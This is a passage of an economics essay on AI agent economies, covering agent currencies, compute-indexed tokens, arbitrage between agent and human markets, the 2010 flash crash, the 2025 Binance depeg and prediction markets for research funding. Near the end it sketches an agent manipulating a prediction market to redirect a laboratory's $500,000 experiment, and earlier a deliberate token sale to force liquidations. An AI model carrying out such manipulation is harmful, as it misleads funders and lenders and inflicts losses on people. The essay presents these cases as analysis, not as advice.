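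Restrictions also have to be broad and lasting to give an issuer much independence. Klein and Shambaugh found that long-standing, widely applied controls broke the link between domestic and foreign interest rates in countries with fixed exchange rates. Temporary controls on a few kinds of transaction gave no more independence than free movement of capital. An operator that restricts withdrawals only in emergencies may save its reserves in a run, but it probably won't have much freedom to issue credits the rest of the time.

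### When one currency circulates on both sides

The trilemma assumes that people in each economy pay with that economy's own money. Benigno, Schilling and Uhlig (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies, currency competition, and the impossible trinity*, ask what happens if they can also pay with a third currency that circulates in both. Their model has a home currency, a foreign currency and a global one, such as a widely used digital token. Its main assumptions are:

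- People can insure against every possible future event, and trading in financial markets is free. Economists call such markets complete.
- The global currency is as useful for payments in each country as the local one.
- Money provides this usefulness as soon as people hold it.
- People in both countries actually use the global currency alongside their own.

Under these conditions, interest rates in the two countries must be equal. Without uncertainty, people at home will hold both the home currency and the token only if neither is gaining value against the other, so the token's price in home currency must stay constant. Its price in foreign currency must stay constant for the same reason. The exchange rate between the two currencies is therefore constant, and interest parity makes the two interest rates equal. With uncertainty, the exchange rate can move, but its expected future value,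 adjusted for risk, equals its present value.

This result is stronger than the trilemma, because even a country that lets its exchange rate float loses its monetary independence. If the home central bank sets its interest rate above the foreign one, people at home stop using the home currency, because they lose more interest by holding it than by holding the token. If it sets a lower rate, people at home stop using the token. That might be welcome, but in the model interest rates can't go below zero, and the two central banks could end up undercutting each other until both rates reach zero.

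The assumptions are strict, and Benigno and colleagues relax two of them. If people can't insure against everything, the interest rates can differ, but Benigno and colleagues expect the difference to be small. If the currencies suit different purchases, the rates can differ within a range. In one of their examples, the width of that range depends on how useful it is to hold a mixture of the two currencies. If an even mixture is 2.5% more useful than the same value of either currency alone, and the foreign rate is 4%, their formula allows a home rate between 3.3% and 4.9%.

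The dollar circulates in both agent and human markets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes stablecoins as the default unit for managing funds and limiting risk in automated finance, including for safety rules such as a maximum daily loss in dollars. An agent market that issued its own credits would probably have to compete with dollar stablecoins from the start.

Benigno and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a country uses dollars alongside its own currency but Americans don't use that country's money. Only the smaller economy then loses its independence. Its currency can keep circulating only if its interest rate is no higher than the dollar rate.

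That would rule out the repeated grants in the report market. Suppose the operator issues 10% more credits every year while the dollar value that agents want to hold stays the same. A dollar then buys 10% more credits each year. If the interest rate on dollar loans is 4%, interest parity implies a rate of 14.4% on credit loans, because lenders want compensation for the credits' lost value. An agent that can pay with either currency has no reason to hold the one that is losing value.

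The operator could require agents to use credits for purchases inside the market. In the model, a home currency that people can't do without survives at any interest rate. But Benigno and colleagues warn central banks against relying on this, because the more they do, the more reason others have to invent ways to pay without their currency. Two agents could likewise avoid credits by agreeing on a deal in the report market and settling it in dollar tokens elsewhere.

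A stablecoin that paid interest would be a stronger competitor. Benigno and colleagues also model a global currency whose issuer invests in interest-bearing bonds and takes a fee from the return. If the fee equals the interest rate, the token's price stays fixed and people use it alongside ordinary money. If the fee is lower, token holders earn a return and ordinary money drops out of use. Credits that paid nothing would face the same problem if an issuer of dollar tokens began sharing its interest with agents.

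### Rey's dilemma

Rey's main argument is that having its own floating currency doesn't protect a country from the global financial cycle. This is Rey's name for the pattern in which capital flows, share prices and lending around the world rise and fall together and with the VIX, an index of how much traders expect US share prices to swing.

Rey fitted a statistical model to quarterly data from 1990 to 2012. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, the VIX fell after about five quarters. European banks then borrowed more relative to their capital, and cross-border lending grew. Rey concludes that banks transmit American monetary conditions to other countries whether their exchange rates are fixed or floating, so the trilemma reduces to a choice between free capital flows and an independent monetary policy.

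The Federal Reserve is only one cause of the cycle. Its unexpected rate changes explained between 4% and 17% of the variation in the VIX, depending on how Rey set up the model.

Klein and Shambaugh reply that independence and insulation are different. The trilemma implies that a floating currency leaves a country's central bank freer to respond to shocks from abroad, not that the country will escape them. During the 2008 financial crisis, Australia, Sweden, Poland and Israel set interest rates for their own economies and let their exchange rates move, which countries inside the euro area couldn't do.

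In *A Tie That Binds*, Obstfeld, Ostry and Qureshi (2019) tested Rey's claim with data from about forty emerging economies between 1986 and 2013. Global financial shocks had larger effects on lending, house prices, bank borrowing and output in countries with fixed exchange rates than in countries with more flexible ones. Floating therefore seems to reduce the effects of these shocks without eliminating them.

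The same investors may own both agents and shares. If share prices fall and they need cash, they will sell credits whether or not the credit's exchange rate floats. A floating rate changes how many dollars they get, and means the issuer doesn't have to supply those dollars.

But this research mostly measures how a large financial centre affects smaller economies. Tomašev and colleagues worry about shocks going the other way, from a small agent economy to a much larger human one. Floating has one clear advantage against such shocks, which is that when owners rush to sell in a crash, the credit's price falls and no issuer has to sell Treasury bills to pay them. The owners still lose money, though, and may cut their spending.

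### Why agents may not need monetary policy

Countries value an independent monetary policy partly because wages and many prices are slow to change. When demand falls, employers seldom cut pay, so they lay people off. A central bank can limit these layoffs by cutting interest rates, which encourages spending, or by letting the currency fall, which makes the country's exports cheaper without wage cuts.

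An agent can change its price at every sale. If the number of credits rises from 100 million to 150 million, the data agent can charge 60 credits instead of 40, and the programming agent 37.5 instead of 25. Once all prices have risen by half, no agent has a reason to produce more than before, so extra credits would do little to end a slump among such agents.

Some amounts would still be slow to change, such as money already in escrow, prices in long contracts and spending limits that owners have set. If an owner caps an agent's spending at 1,000 credits a day and prices rise by half, the agent can buy a third less until the owner notices and raises the cap. Prices in an agent market may therefore be sticky mostly where people set the numbers.

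Issuing credits would still affect who gets what. After the grant, the medical research agents hold a third of all credits, however fast other agents raise their prices, and can outbid others for data and processor time inside the market. The grant also lowers the value of the credits that existing holders have. Tomašev and colleagues similarly see agent currencies as a way to direct agents' effort toward goals that ordinary markets neglect.

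The operator could fund the research agents without an independent currency by charging a fee on trades and giving them the proceeds, while keeping every credit worth $1. With or without an independent currency, recipients who can sell their credits for dollars may take the money and do no research. The grant would work better if they could spend the credits only on research, but that requires restricting conversion and trade, not letting the price float.

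### Currencies tied to computing

Several researchers want agents' money to follow the price of computing, because computing is many agents' largest expense. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token whose dollar value follows an index of AI model prices for a standard mix of work. For each model, the index takes the median price across the companies that sell access to it. It then averages across models, smooths the result and limits how far it can move in one period. If the index rises by 20%, the issuer redeems a token for $1.20 instead of $1.

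The token would let an agent budget in computing, the resource it needs. A balance that pays for a thousand tasks today would still pay for roughly a thousand after computing prices rose. But if computing prices halved, the value of 10,000 tokens would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, a loss to any owner who meant to spend the money on something else.

The trilemma still applies to this design. The issuer gives up monetary policy by creating tokens only when somebody deposits dollar stablecoins of equal value. In return, the token keeps a fixed value in computing, and owners can normally convert it. Under stress, the issuer also gives up free conversion. It queues redemptions if they exceed a cap or would leave too little in reserve, and stops issuing and redeeming tokens if reserves fall below a lower limit.

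Queues are likely if computing gets more expensive, because the issuer's debts rise with the index but its dollar reserves don't. Suppose the issuer starts with reserves worth 150% of what it owes, must keep at least 105%, and lets the index rise by at most 1% a day. If the index rose 1% every day and nobody deposited or redeemed, the issuer would fall below its minimum on the 36th day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real issuer would need either large spare reserves at the start or reserves that earn enough to keep up with the index.

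In simulations and a test with a team of six agents, Li and colleagues found that the token kept agents' capacity to work steadier when computing costs jumped and made different agents' quotes easier to compare. These results are useful, but they don't show that a crash among agents would do less harm to people. The token could even tie the agent and human economies more closely. If other buyers pushed up the price of computing, the issuer would owe more to every holder, and a run on the token would drain a reserve of ordinary dollar stablecoins.

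In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what AI research agents should use to pay each other for data, ideas and laboratory time. They think ordinary currencies may be too slow and too heavily regulated for many tiny payments, and that volatile digital assets make long projects hard to plan. They suggest credits backed by standard units of computing power or energy, but say researchers need to test the options. Their objection to ordinary currencies applies less to dollar stablecoins, which agents already use for payments under ten cents.

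They also propose vouchers for priority access to public computing clusters. An agent that developed a treatment for a neglected disease could earn a voucher and use it or trade it for something else it needed. The issuer doesn't promise dollars, so a run can't drain its reserves, but it can still promise too much computing time. If a cluster has a million processor hours to give away each month and the issuer hands out vouchers for 1.5 million, some holders will have to wait, just as some owners of credits would go unpaid. Vouchers look better suited to allocating scarce computing time among research projects than to protecting people from a crash.

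### Testing whether a currency insulates

An operator could test how quickly agents adjust their prices by giving every agent 10% more credits overnight. If prices rose by about 10% within an hour, extra credits would be useless for ending a slump, and the operator could give up monetary policy without losing much.

Testing for insulation would require at least three small markets with similar agents and owners, and a limit on how much real money anyone could lose. Agents would pay with dollar stablecoins in the first market, floating credits that owners could convert freely in the second, and credits with a fixed price and restricted conversion in the third. Researchers would then cause the same failure in each market, for example by setting two agents to bid against each other for data. They would record how many dollars owners withdrew, how much owners lost, and how far sales fell at cloud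 companies and other outside suppliers.

If people outside these markets were hurt less in both markets with credits than in the dollar market, a separate currency would provide some insulation. If they were hurt less only in the market with restricted conversion, the protection would come from the restriction, and an operator could get much the same protection by limiting withdrawals of dollar tokens. The researchers should also repeat the test while letting agents in the floating market settle in dollar tokens if they prefer. If most of them abandon credits as soon as the price starts to swing, a floating currency would offer little protection when people most needed it.

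## Whether arbitrage carries prices across

Prices in an agent market can affect prices outside it through arbitrage, even if nobody can exchange credits for dollars. If shipping data costs $40 in the report market and $50 outside, traders buy it inside and sell it outside until this is no longer profitable. Economists call the result the law of one price, meaning that the same good should cost the same in two markets, apart from the cost of trading between them.

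### How far apart two prices can be

That cost has three parts. A trader pays fees in both markets (*t*), pays to convert one currency into the other (*c*), and needs some reward for tying up money and for the risk that one price moves before both halves of the deal are done (*k*). If *a* is the price in the agent market, in dollars, and *h* is the price in the human market, arbitrage can't make a profit as long as

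|*h* − *a*| ≤ *t* + *c* + *k*

This range is the no-arbitrage band. If the data costs $40 in the agent market and the three costs are $2, $2.50 and $1.50, the outside price can be anywhere from $34 to $46 without giving traders a reason to act. A disturbance that moves the agents' price by a dollar or two may therefore never affect the outside price.

Arbitrage can also cost more in one direction than the other. Suppose the operator sells credits freely but won't redeem them. When data is cheap inside the agent market, a trader can buy credits, spend them on data and sell the data outside for dollars. When data is expensive inside, the trader has to sell it there for credits, which can't be redeemed for dollars. A ban on redemption can therefore help keep a price spike inside the agent market, but it does little to stop a crash from spreading.

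### Trade without convertible credits

Banning the exchange of credits and dollars in both directions wouldn't break the link between inside and outside prices either, if at least two goods can cross. Suppose code costs 25 credits inside and $50 outside, and data costs 40 credits inside and $40 outside. A trader with 25 credits buys code, sells it outside for $50, buys data there for $40 and sells that inside for 40 credits. The trader has gained 15 credits and $10, and nobody has exchanged a credit for a dollar. As others copy this, code becomes more expensive relative to data inside and cheaper relative to data outside.

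If data were the only thing that could cross between the agents' market and the outside one, a trader who sold data for dollars couldn't turn them back into credits to buy more. The sales would just set an unofficial exchange rate. If a 40-credit dataset sold outside for $30, for example, a credit would be worth 75 cents.

A buyer can also link the markets by using what it buys rather than reselling it, as the furniture chain does when it buys a forecast from an agent instead of an analyst.

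Digital goods could make the link between inside and outside prices unusually strong. An arbitrageur in wheat has to buy another tonne for each tonne sold, which raises the price where wheat is cheap. Someone who buys a dataset once can sell copies to a hundred outside customers, unless an enforced licence forbids it. The outside price could then fall a long way while the inside price hardly changes.

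### How far a fall spreads

How much of a price fall in the agent market reaches an outside market depends on the outside market's size. Suppose a token gives its holder a day's use of a processor and trades for $100 both in the agent market and on an outside exchange. In the agent market, an automated pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. It charges no fees and sets prices by keeping the product of its token and dollar balances constant at 100 million.

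An agent now sells 100 tokens to the pool. With 1,100 tokens, the pool must hold 100,000,000 / 1,100 = $90,909, so it pays the agent $9,091. The price of the next small trade is the pool's dollars divided by its tokens, which is now about $82.64.

Arbitrageurs buy tokens from the pool and sell them outside until the two prices meet. If the outside exchange works by the same formula, the outcome depends on its size:

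| Size of outside pool | Tokens that arbitrageurs move | Final price in both markets | Fall in outside price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside market | 0 | $82.64 | – |
| Same size | 50 | $90.70 | 9.3% |
| 9 times as large | 90 | $98.03 | 2.0% |
| 99 times as large | 99 | $99.80 | 0.2% |

Arbitrage spreads the sale across the agent market and the outside market in proportion to their size. When the outside market is large, the agents' price recovers most of its fall. Outsiders' losses are small if their market is deep but serious if it is thin, so even a small agent market might move the price of a thinly traded good, such as shipping data for a single port.

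Costs reduce the effect on the outside price. If moving a token costs $5 and the outside pool is nine times as large, arbitrageurs stop after about 66 tokens, when the price is about $93.50 inside and $98.55 outside. The outside price falls by 1.5%, compared with 2% without costs. This sale would have no effect outside only if the cost exceeded the initial price gap of $17.36 a token.

### Bitcoin in Korea

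Prices of the same asset can diverge when moving money between markets is costly, as it is when governments restrict capital flows. Makarov and Schoar (2019), in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, studied trades on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Bitcoin prices on exchanges in the same country were usually within 1% of each other. Between December 2017 and February 2018, however, the gap between South Korea and the United States reached 40% for several days.

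At that gap, a trader could buy a bitcoin in the United States for $10,000 and sell it in Korea for won worth $14,000. Moving the bitcoin was easy, but the trader then had to convert the won into dollars and get them out of Korea. BloombergQuint's *Bitcoin's 43% Arbitrage Trade Is a Lot Tougher Than It Looks* reports that some traders feared that buying foreign currency for this purpose would trigger money-laundering inquiries.

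Makarov and Schoar have good evidence that the capital controls mattered. On the same exchanges, they compared the prices of cryptocurrencies quoted in other cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin in ethereum. Capital controls can't easily restrict these trades because they involve no won or dollars, and the price gaps were about a tenth as large. The risk of an exchange failing or being hacked was the same for both kinds of trade, so it can't explain the difference.

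The controls were only part of the explanation. Large institutions could probably have got around them, yet arbitrageurs left at least $2 billion of profit unclaimed in those three months. Makarov and Schoar conclude that too little money was available for arbitrage. When traders moved funds to the countries with the largest gaps, nobody immediately replaced those funds elsewhere.

Bitcoin usually cost more outside the United States and Europe than in the United States, and almost never less. Makarov and Schoar suggest that people value bitcoin more where capital controls are tight. Similarly, if the report market's operator restricted withdrawals, owners who wanted their money out might bid up the price of any dataset they could resell. A jump in the credit price of shipping data could then reflect owners trying to get their money out rather than a problem at the port.

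### Prediction markets

Prediction markets allow a cleaner test, because two contracts on the same event often end up worth exactly the same. On Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If both together cost 95 cents, a trader who buys the pair is sure of a 5-cent profit. A trader who buys "yes" on every candidate in an election for less than $1 in total is also sure of a profit.

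Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 86 million orders for markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made $39.6 million from such gaps. The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of that. The top account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, a pace that suggests it was a bot.

Very little of this profit came from linking separate markets. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for pairs of markets whose outcomes depended on each other, such as one on an election's winner and another on the winning margin. They checked the results by hand and were left with 13 usable pairs, all about the 2024 US election. Traders made about $95,000 from these, or 0.2% of the total. Arbitrage seems to work much better within a market, where the connection between contracts is obvious,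 than between markets where somebody has to discover it.

The $39.6 million estimate may be far too high. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases by one account within about an hour as parts of a single deal. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only deals that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or converted within about ten seconds of buying the contracts. For the same year, they found $291,424 in arbitrage between outcomes of the same event, about a hundredth of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues attribute to this type of arbitrage.

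Gebele and colleagues also found the most direct evidence on conversion rules. In a race between A, B and C, "no" on A plus "no" on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar plus "yes" on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders convert the first bundle into the second immediately, but not the reverse. A trader can therefore take the profit at once when the "no" contracts are too cheap, but generally has to wait for the result when the "yes" contracts are too cheap.

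In sampled hours of trading from April and May 2026, the researchers found 36 profitable gaps in the direction that traders could convert and 2,098 in the other. Under an older version of Polymarket that allowed neither conversion, the two directions had similar numbers of gaps. The older data come from a different period and trading system, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversion caused the difference, but it is hard to think of another cause for one that large. If the same holds for agent markets, the operator's conversion rules will strongly influence how closely prices there follow outside prices.

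Price gaps are also common between platforms, where no conversion is possible. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched equivalent contracts among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. Even for the most heavily traded contracts, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% apart after costs. Before the 2024 US presidential election, contract prices on Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average and sometimes by 7, despite billions of dollars in trading.

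The cost of tying up money explains part of this. A trader who pays 97 cents for a pair of contracts that will pay $1 in a year earns 3.1%, which is less than they would earn by lending the money at 4%. Contracts that look identical may also differ. Kalshi settles bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, and Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. The election contracts differed too, because Polymarket paid when news organisations called the race, and Kalshi paid when the winner took office. Two datasets on the same port might cover different ships, and a trader who treated them as identical could lose money.

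### AI agents as arbitrageurs

AI systems could link prices more closely by finding connections that people miss. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Zhai, 2026) used contract wording and platform data to identify 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 Polymarket contracts. In a simulation, a trader who took every arbitrage opportunity from these relations earned 3.5% a week after fees. Compounded for a year, that return would multiply the trader's money about sixfold, though real returns would shrink as soon as several traders tried it. Price gaps lasted longer where the relations were harder to find, so cheaper and better language models should shorten them.

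There is little evidence yet that AI agents do much arbitrage. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade between January and March 2026. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, and an average of 1.1% in a shorter trial on Polymarket. But they were betting on events rather than looking for arbitrage, their trades were too small to affect prices, and newer models have since replaced them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed thousands of agents that traded cryptocurrencies with their users' money, and found no sign that the agents could predict which way prices would move.

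*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertise AI and found that most of the investment agents among them don't trade autonomously. When agents do look for price gaps between blockchains, transaction costs often exceed the gap, and an agent that trades in a regular pattern lets others guess its next order and trade ahead of it, according to *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026).

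Access is getting easier, however. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets its customers' agents trade Kalshi contracts alongside their other investments. The customer approves a set of rules, which then run as fixed code. Arbitrage spreads prices between markets in much the same way whether an AI agent, a simple bot or a person does it, and simple bots already do it well where the connection is obvious.

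### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash shows how quickly arbitrage can carry a fall in prices between the futures market and the stock market. E-mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. SPY, which trades on the stock market, is a fund that holds the shares in that index. Because both track the same index, traders buy whichever becomes cheaper and sell the other.

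WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that a fund manager's program began selling E-minis that afternoon at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 E-Mini contracts, while those who wanted to add to them bought only 50,000. Arbitrageurs bought some of the rest and sold SPY and individual shares, which carried the fall into a stock market with few buyers left. Standing orders to buy SPY had dropped to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

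The loss of buyers made the spread of the price drop much worse. In the token example, if the outside pool had shrunk by three quarters before the sale, to 2.25 times the size of the agents' pool, the outside price would have fallen by 5.9% instead of 2%. An outside market that is usually deep may become shallow in a crisis.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Buyers came back, and the price of E-minis began to rise, followed by SPY, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The recovery reached the stock market even though the pause covered only futures, which suggests that arbitrage carries price rises between markets as well as falls.

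The pause didn't prevent a second crisis from starting at about the same time in the shares of individual companies. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell almost 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). An advisory committee to the regulators later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports.

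*The Flash Crash*, a study of individual E-mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved much as they had on the three previous days, although Tomašev and colleagues blame high-frequency trading. The crash is better evidence of how fast prices spread than of who started the fall. It is an extreme case because both markets used dollars, traded nearly the same thing and charged very little. An agent market with its own credits and a few hundred datasets would have a much wider no-arbitrage band.

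### When arbitrageurs run out of money

Arbitrage can also fail when the gap between two markets is largest. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that arbitrage usually involves both capital and risk, though textbooks describe it as involving neither. A small number of specialists do most of it, using other people's money.

Suppose an arbitrage fund spends $900 of its investors' money on ten tokens at $90 each in the agent market. It also borrows ten tokens in the outside market and sells them there for $100 each, expecting the gap to close. But the agents' price drops to $75 and the outside price stays the same. The fund has lost $150 on paper, a sixth of the investors' money, although the wider gap makes the trade more attractive than when it began. If the loss scares the investors into withdrawing their money, the fund has to sell its tokens at $75 or less,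 which widens the gap further.

When arbitrage fails, a fall in prices can stay where it started, which protects the outside market. But this protection is unreliable. In 2010 the link between futures and shares lasted long enough for the fall to spread from futures to shares, and the link between bitcoin prices in Korea and elsewhere was weakest when the price was rising fastest. A failing arbitrage fund may also have to sell its other investments, which could include ordinary shares.

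A weak link between the two markets also hurts the agent market. In the token example, arbitrage with the larger outside pool would have brought the price back to $98. Without it, the price would have stayed at $82.64, and every agent that needed to sell would have received less.

### What would close the link

An operator could close this channel completely only by sealing the market, so that nobody could sell or use anything from it outside. It can more easily isolate goods that agents buy from one another to make a finished product. For example, the report market could forbid agents to resell shipping data and code outside but still let the furniture chain buy forecasts. The prices of data and code could then move more freely without directly affecting outside sellers, though the price of forecasts would remain linked to what analysts charge.

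For goods that can move between the agent and human markets, the operator can use fees, delays and limits on conversion to widen the band of price gaps that are too small for arbitrage to be profitable. Price disturbances within the band then don't reach the other market at all, but larger ones still partly carry over.

To test whether arbitrage carries prices across, researchers would need second-by-second prices for the same good inside and outside the agent market, along with fees and the number of orders waiting at each price. They would then look for shocks that clearly began inside, such as two badly configured agents bidding against each other, and measure how much each price moves to close the gap. In the token example with the larger outside pool and no costs, movement in the outside price closes about 11% of the gap. A figure close to zero in real data would mean that arbitrage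 exposes outsiders to little risk from such shocks.

The operator could also forbid outside resale for a random half of its datasets and enforce the ban. If outside prices followed the agents' prices only for the datasets that could still be resold, arbitrage would be the cause. If they followed for both halves, either resellers would be evading the ban or people outside would be reacting to the agents' prices without trading in the agent market.

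## Whether prices set by agents move real asset prices

Prices in an agent market can affect people who never trade there. A timber trader may buy after the price of shipping data jumps, and other traders may copy her without knowing why she bought. A lender may revalue the collateral behind a loan, and a furniture maker may postpone a new factory. No money passes between these people and the agent market, so limits on conversion don't affect them.

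### Why people act on prices

Economists call the influence of prices on real decisions the feedback effect. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) argue in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* that although managers usually know more about their firm than traders do, managers can learn from a price as long as traders know something they don't. A furniture maker knows its own costs better than any trader, but traders may collectively know more about next year's demand for furniture. Goldstein (2022) adds in *Information in Financial Markets and Its Real Effects* that creditors, regulators, customers and employees can learn from prices too.

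Suppose traders mistakenly push the furniture maker's shares from $50 down to $40. The managers read this as a sign of weak demand and cancel a factory that would have been profitable, which leaves each share worth only $45. The $40 price is now closer to the shares' value, but only because it led to a bad decision, so judging it by how well it predicted profits would overrate it. Bond and colleagues therefore want economists to judge prices by how much they improve real decisions.

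The effect can be large. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in another paper titled *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, estimated how a firm's valuation affects its chance of being taken over. A drop from the 75th percentile of valuations to the 25th raised that chance by seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%. Earlier studies had found only a weak relation because share prices also rise when investors expect a takeover, which hides the effect.

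Feedback also changes what traders reveal. If a trader learns that a planned factory will lose money and sells the firm's shares, the managers may notice the fall in the share price and cancel the factory. The firm then loses less, so the trader earns less from selling. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang conclude in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that bad news enters prices more slowly than good news.

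This research concerns share prices, which many people already trust. Managers would need similar trust in an agent market's price before they acted on it, and that trust would be harder to build if, as Brunnermeier argues, people couldn't tell why agents were trading. AI systems might act on the price sooner than managers would. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, suggests that many automated agents could read the same public probability and respond almost simultaneously, though it describes its strongest claims about AI as speculative.

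### A small market and a large loan

A loan contract can require a lender to act on a price even if the lender doesn't believe it. In the arbitrage example, an agent sold 100 processor tokens to a small automated pool for $9,091, which cut the pool's price from $100 to $82.64.

Suppose a lender outside the agent market uses a price feed from this pool. One of its borrowers owes $700,000 and has pledged 5,000 tokens and $500,000 of ordinary shares. The contract caps the loan at 75% of the collateral's value. At $100 a token, the collateral is worth $1 million and the loan is 70% of that. At $82.64, the collateral is worth about $913,000 and the loan is almost 77% of it. To get back to 75%, the lender has to sell about $60,000 of the borrower's shares and use the money to pay down the loan. If 100 borrowers have the same arrangement, a $9,091 sale in the agent market forces about $6 million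 of share sales.

The lender could make things worse by selling tokens instead. If it sold just 1,000 to the pool, the price would drop below $23, and every borrower would owe more than their collateral was worth.

Someone could also do this deliberately. The agent that sold 100 tokens received $9,091 for tokens that had been worth $10,000, a loss of about $909. If its owner had first bet that the shares would fall, the bet could easily have earned more than that.

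The result depends on how the lender measures the price. If the dip lasted five minutes and the lender used an hourly average, it would value each token at $98.55. It would have to sell shares only if the average fell below $86.67.

### Binance in October 2025

Something similar happened to customers of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 10 October 2025. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China, as Bloomberg Law's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reports. In one day, exchanges closed a record $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

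Some Binance customers had pledged USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as collateral for loans. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance but stayed at 99 cents on the trading platforms Curve and Uniswap. Binance valued the collateral at the price on its own exchange, which most buyers had left. A customer who had borrowed $75,000 against $100,000 of USDe would have had only $65,000 of collateral by Binance's measure.

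Tokens that represent other cryptocurrencies fell even further. WBETH, which represents ether that earns a return, dropped to about $431 on Binance, while ether itself never went below $3,435, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. Arbitrageurs would normally have closed such a gap, but *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* (Oramas, 2025) reports that Binance's overloaded systems shut out the professional dealers and hampered trading between exchanges.

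Binance paid $283 million in compensation but denied that the mispriced collateral caused the wider crash. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) gives Binance's timeline, in which the market hit bottom at about 21:20 UTC and the worst mispricing began after 21:36. Binance has an interest in this account, but it is supported by figures from the data firm CoinGecko, which show that exchanges had already closed $6.93 billion of positions between 20:50 and 21:30. The episode is therefore good evidence that one market's faulty price can force sales, but not that it can start a general crash.

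The world's largest crypto exchange ran short of buyers for these tokens within an hour. AI agents didn't cause this, but a small agent market might be short of buyers most of the time.

### Why lenders can't just ignore the market

LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) contrasts Binance with Aave, an automated lending service on blockchains. Aave valued USDe the same as USDT, another dollar token, regardless of what USDe traded for. It avoided mass liquidations that day because that assumption turned out to be right.

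The same approach loses the lender money when a token really has lost value. Suppose the processor token falls to $40 for good, but the lender still values it at $100 and lends up to 75% of that. Anyone can buy a token for $40, borrow $75 against it and never repay, making $35 per token at the lender's expense. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) calls this trade oracle arbitrage, because price feeds are called oracles in blockchain systems.

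Stream's xUSD, another token meant to hold its value, lost part of its reserves and collapsed in November 2025, within a month of the Binance episode. Depositors in lending markets that accepted xUSD as collateral bore $229.3 million of the $256.4 million in losses.

Li and Xu studied 15 such collapses over three years, with total losses of $686.8 million. Lenders who had never held the failed token bore 66% of the losses, and its holders bore 27%. These figures show that replacing a bad price feed with a fixed number can move the losses from borrowers to lenders. The study isn't evidence that fixed prices do more damage than market prices, because Li and Xu chose events in which lenders had valued a token above its market price.

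After the crash of 10 October, Binance added the rate at which holders can redeem each token to its price calculations and set a minimum price for USDe. The crypto news site Yellow reports that Binance had announced on 6 October that it would move away from using its own prices, but the change was not due to start until 14 October, four days after the crash.

A redemption rate provides a check on the price of a token that someone has promised to redeem. But shipping data and research reports have no such rate, and if only agents trade them, there may also be no second market to check their prices against.

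### Betting on research ideas

A sealed agent market could also direct real spending. In their September 2026 paper on AI research agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose prediction markets in which AI critics stake computing credits on research ideas. They expect that with AI, generating ideas will cost almost nothing, while testing them will remain expensive. They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion. Laboratories would gain a lot from any method that ranks ideas accurately before testing.

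Suppose a laboratory can afford one $500,000 experiment and has two proposals. For each proposal, agents trade a contract that pays one credit if the experiment succeeds. One credit buys an hour of processor time, and nobody can convert credits into dollars. The contract for proposal A trades at 0.60 credits and the contract for B at 0.40, which suggests that A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 40% chance. The laboratory plans to fund A.

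An agent that wants B funded buys 1,000 B contracts at an average of 0.55 credits each. This raises the price to 0.70, so the laboratory now funds B. If B's true chance of success is 40%, the agent can expect to get back 400 of the 550 credits it spent. It has redirected $500,000 at an expected loss of 150 hours of processor time, even though the market was sealed.

The agent might even get B funded for free by betting against A instead. If it drives A's price down to 0.30, the laboratory funds B and never tests A. A market that refunds bets on untested ideas would then return the agent's whole stake. The laboratory could discourage this by funding a few low-ranked ideas at random, so that betting against a good idea always carries some risk.

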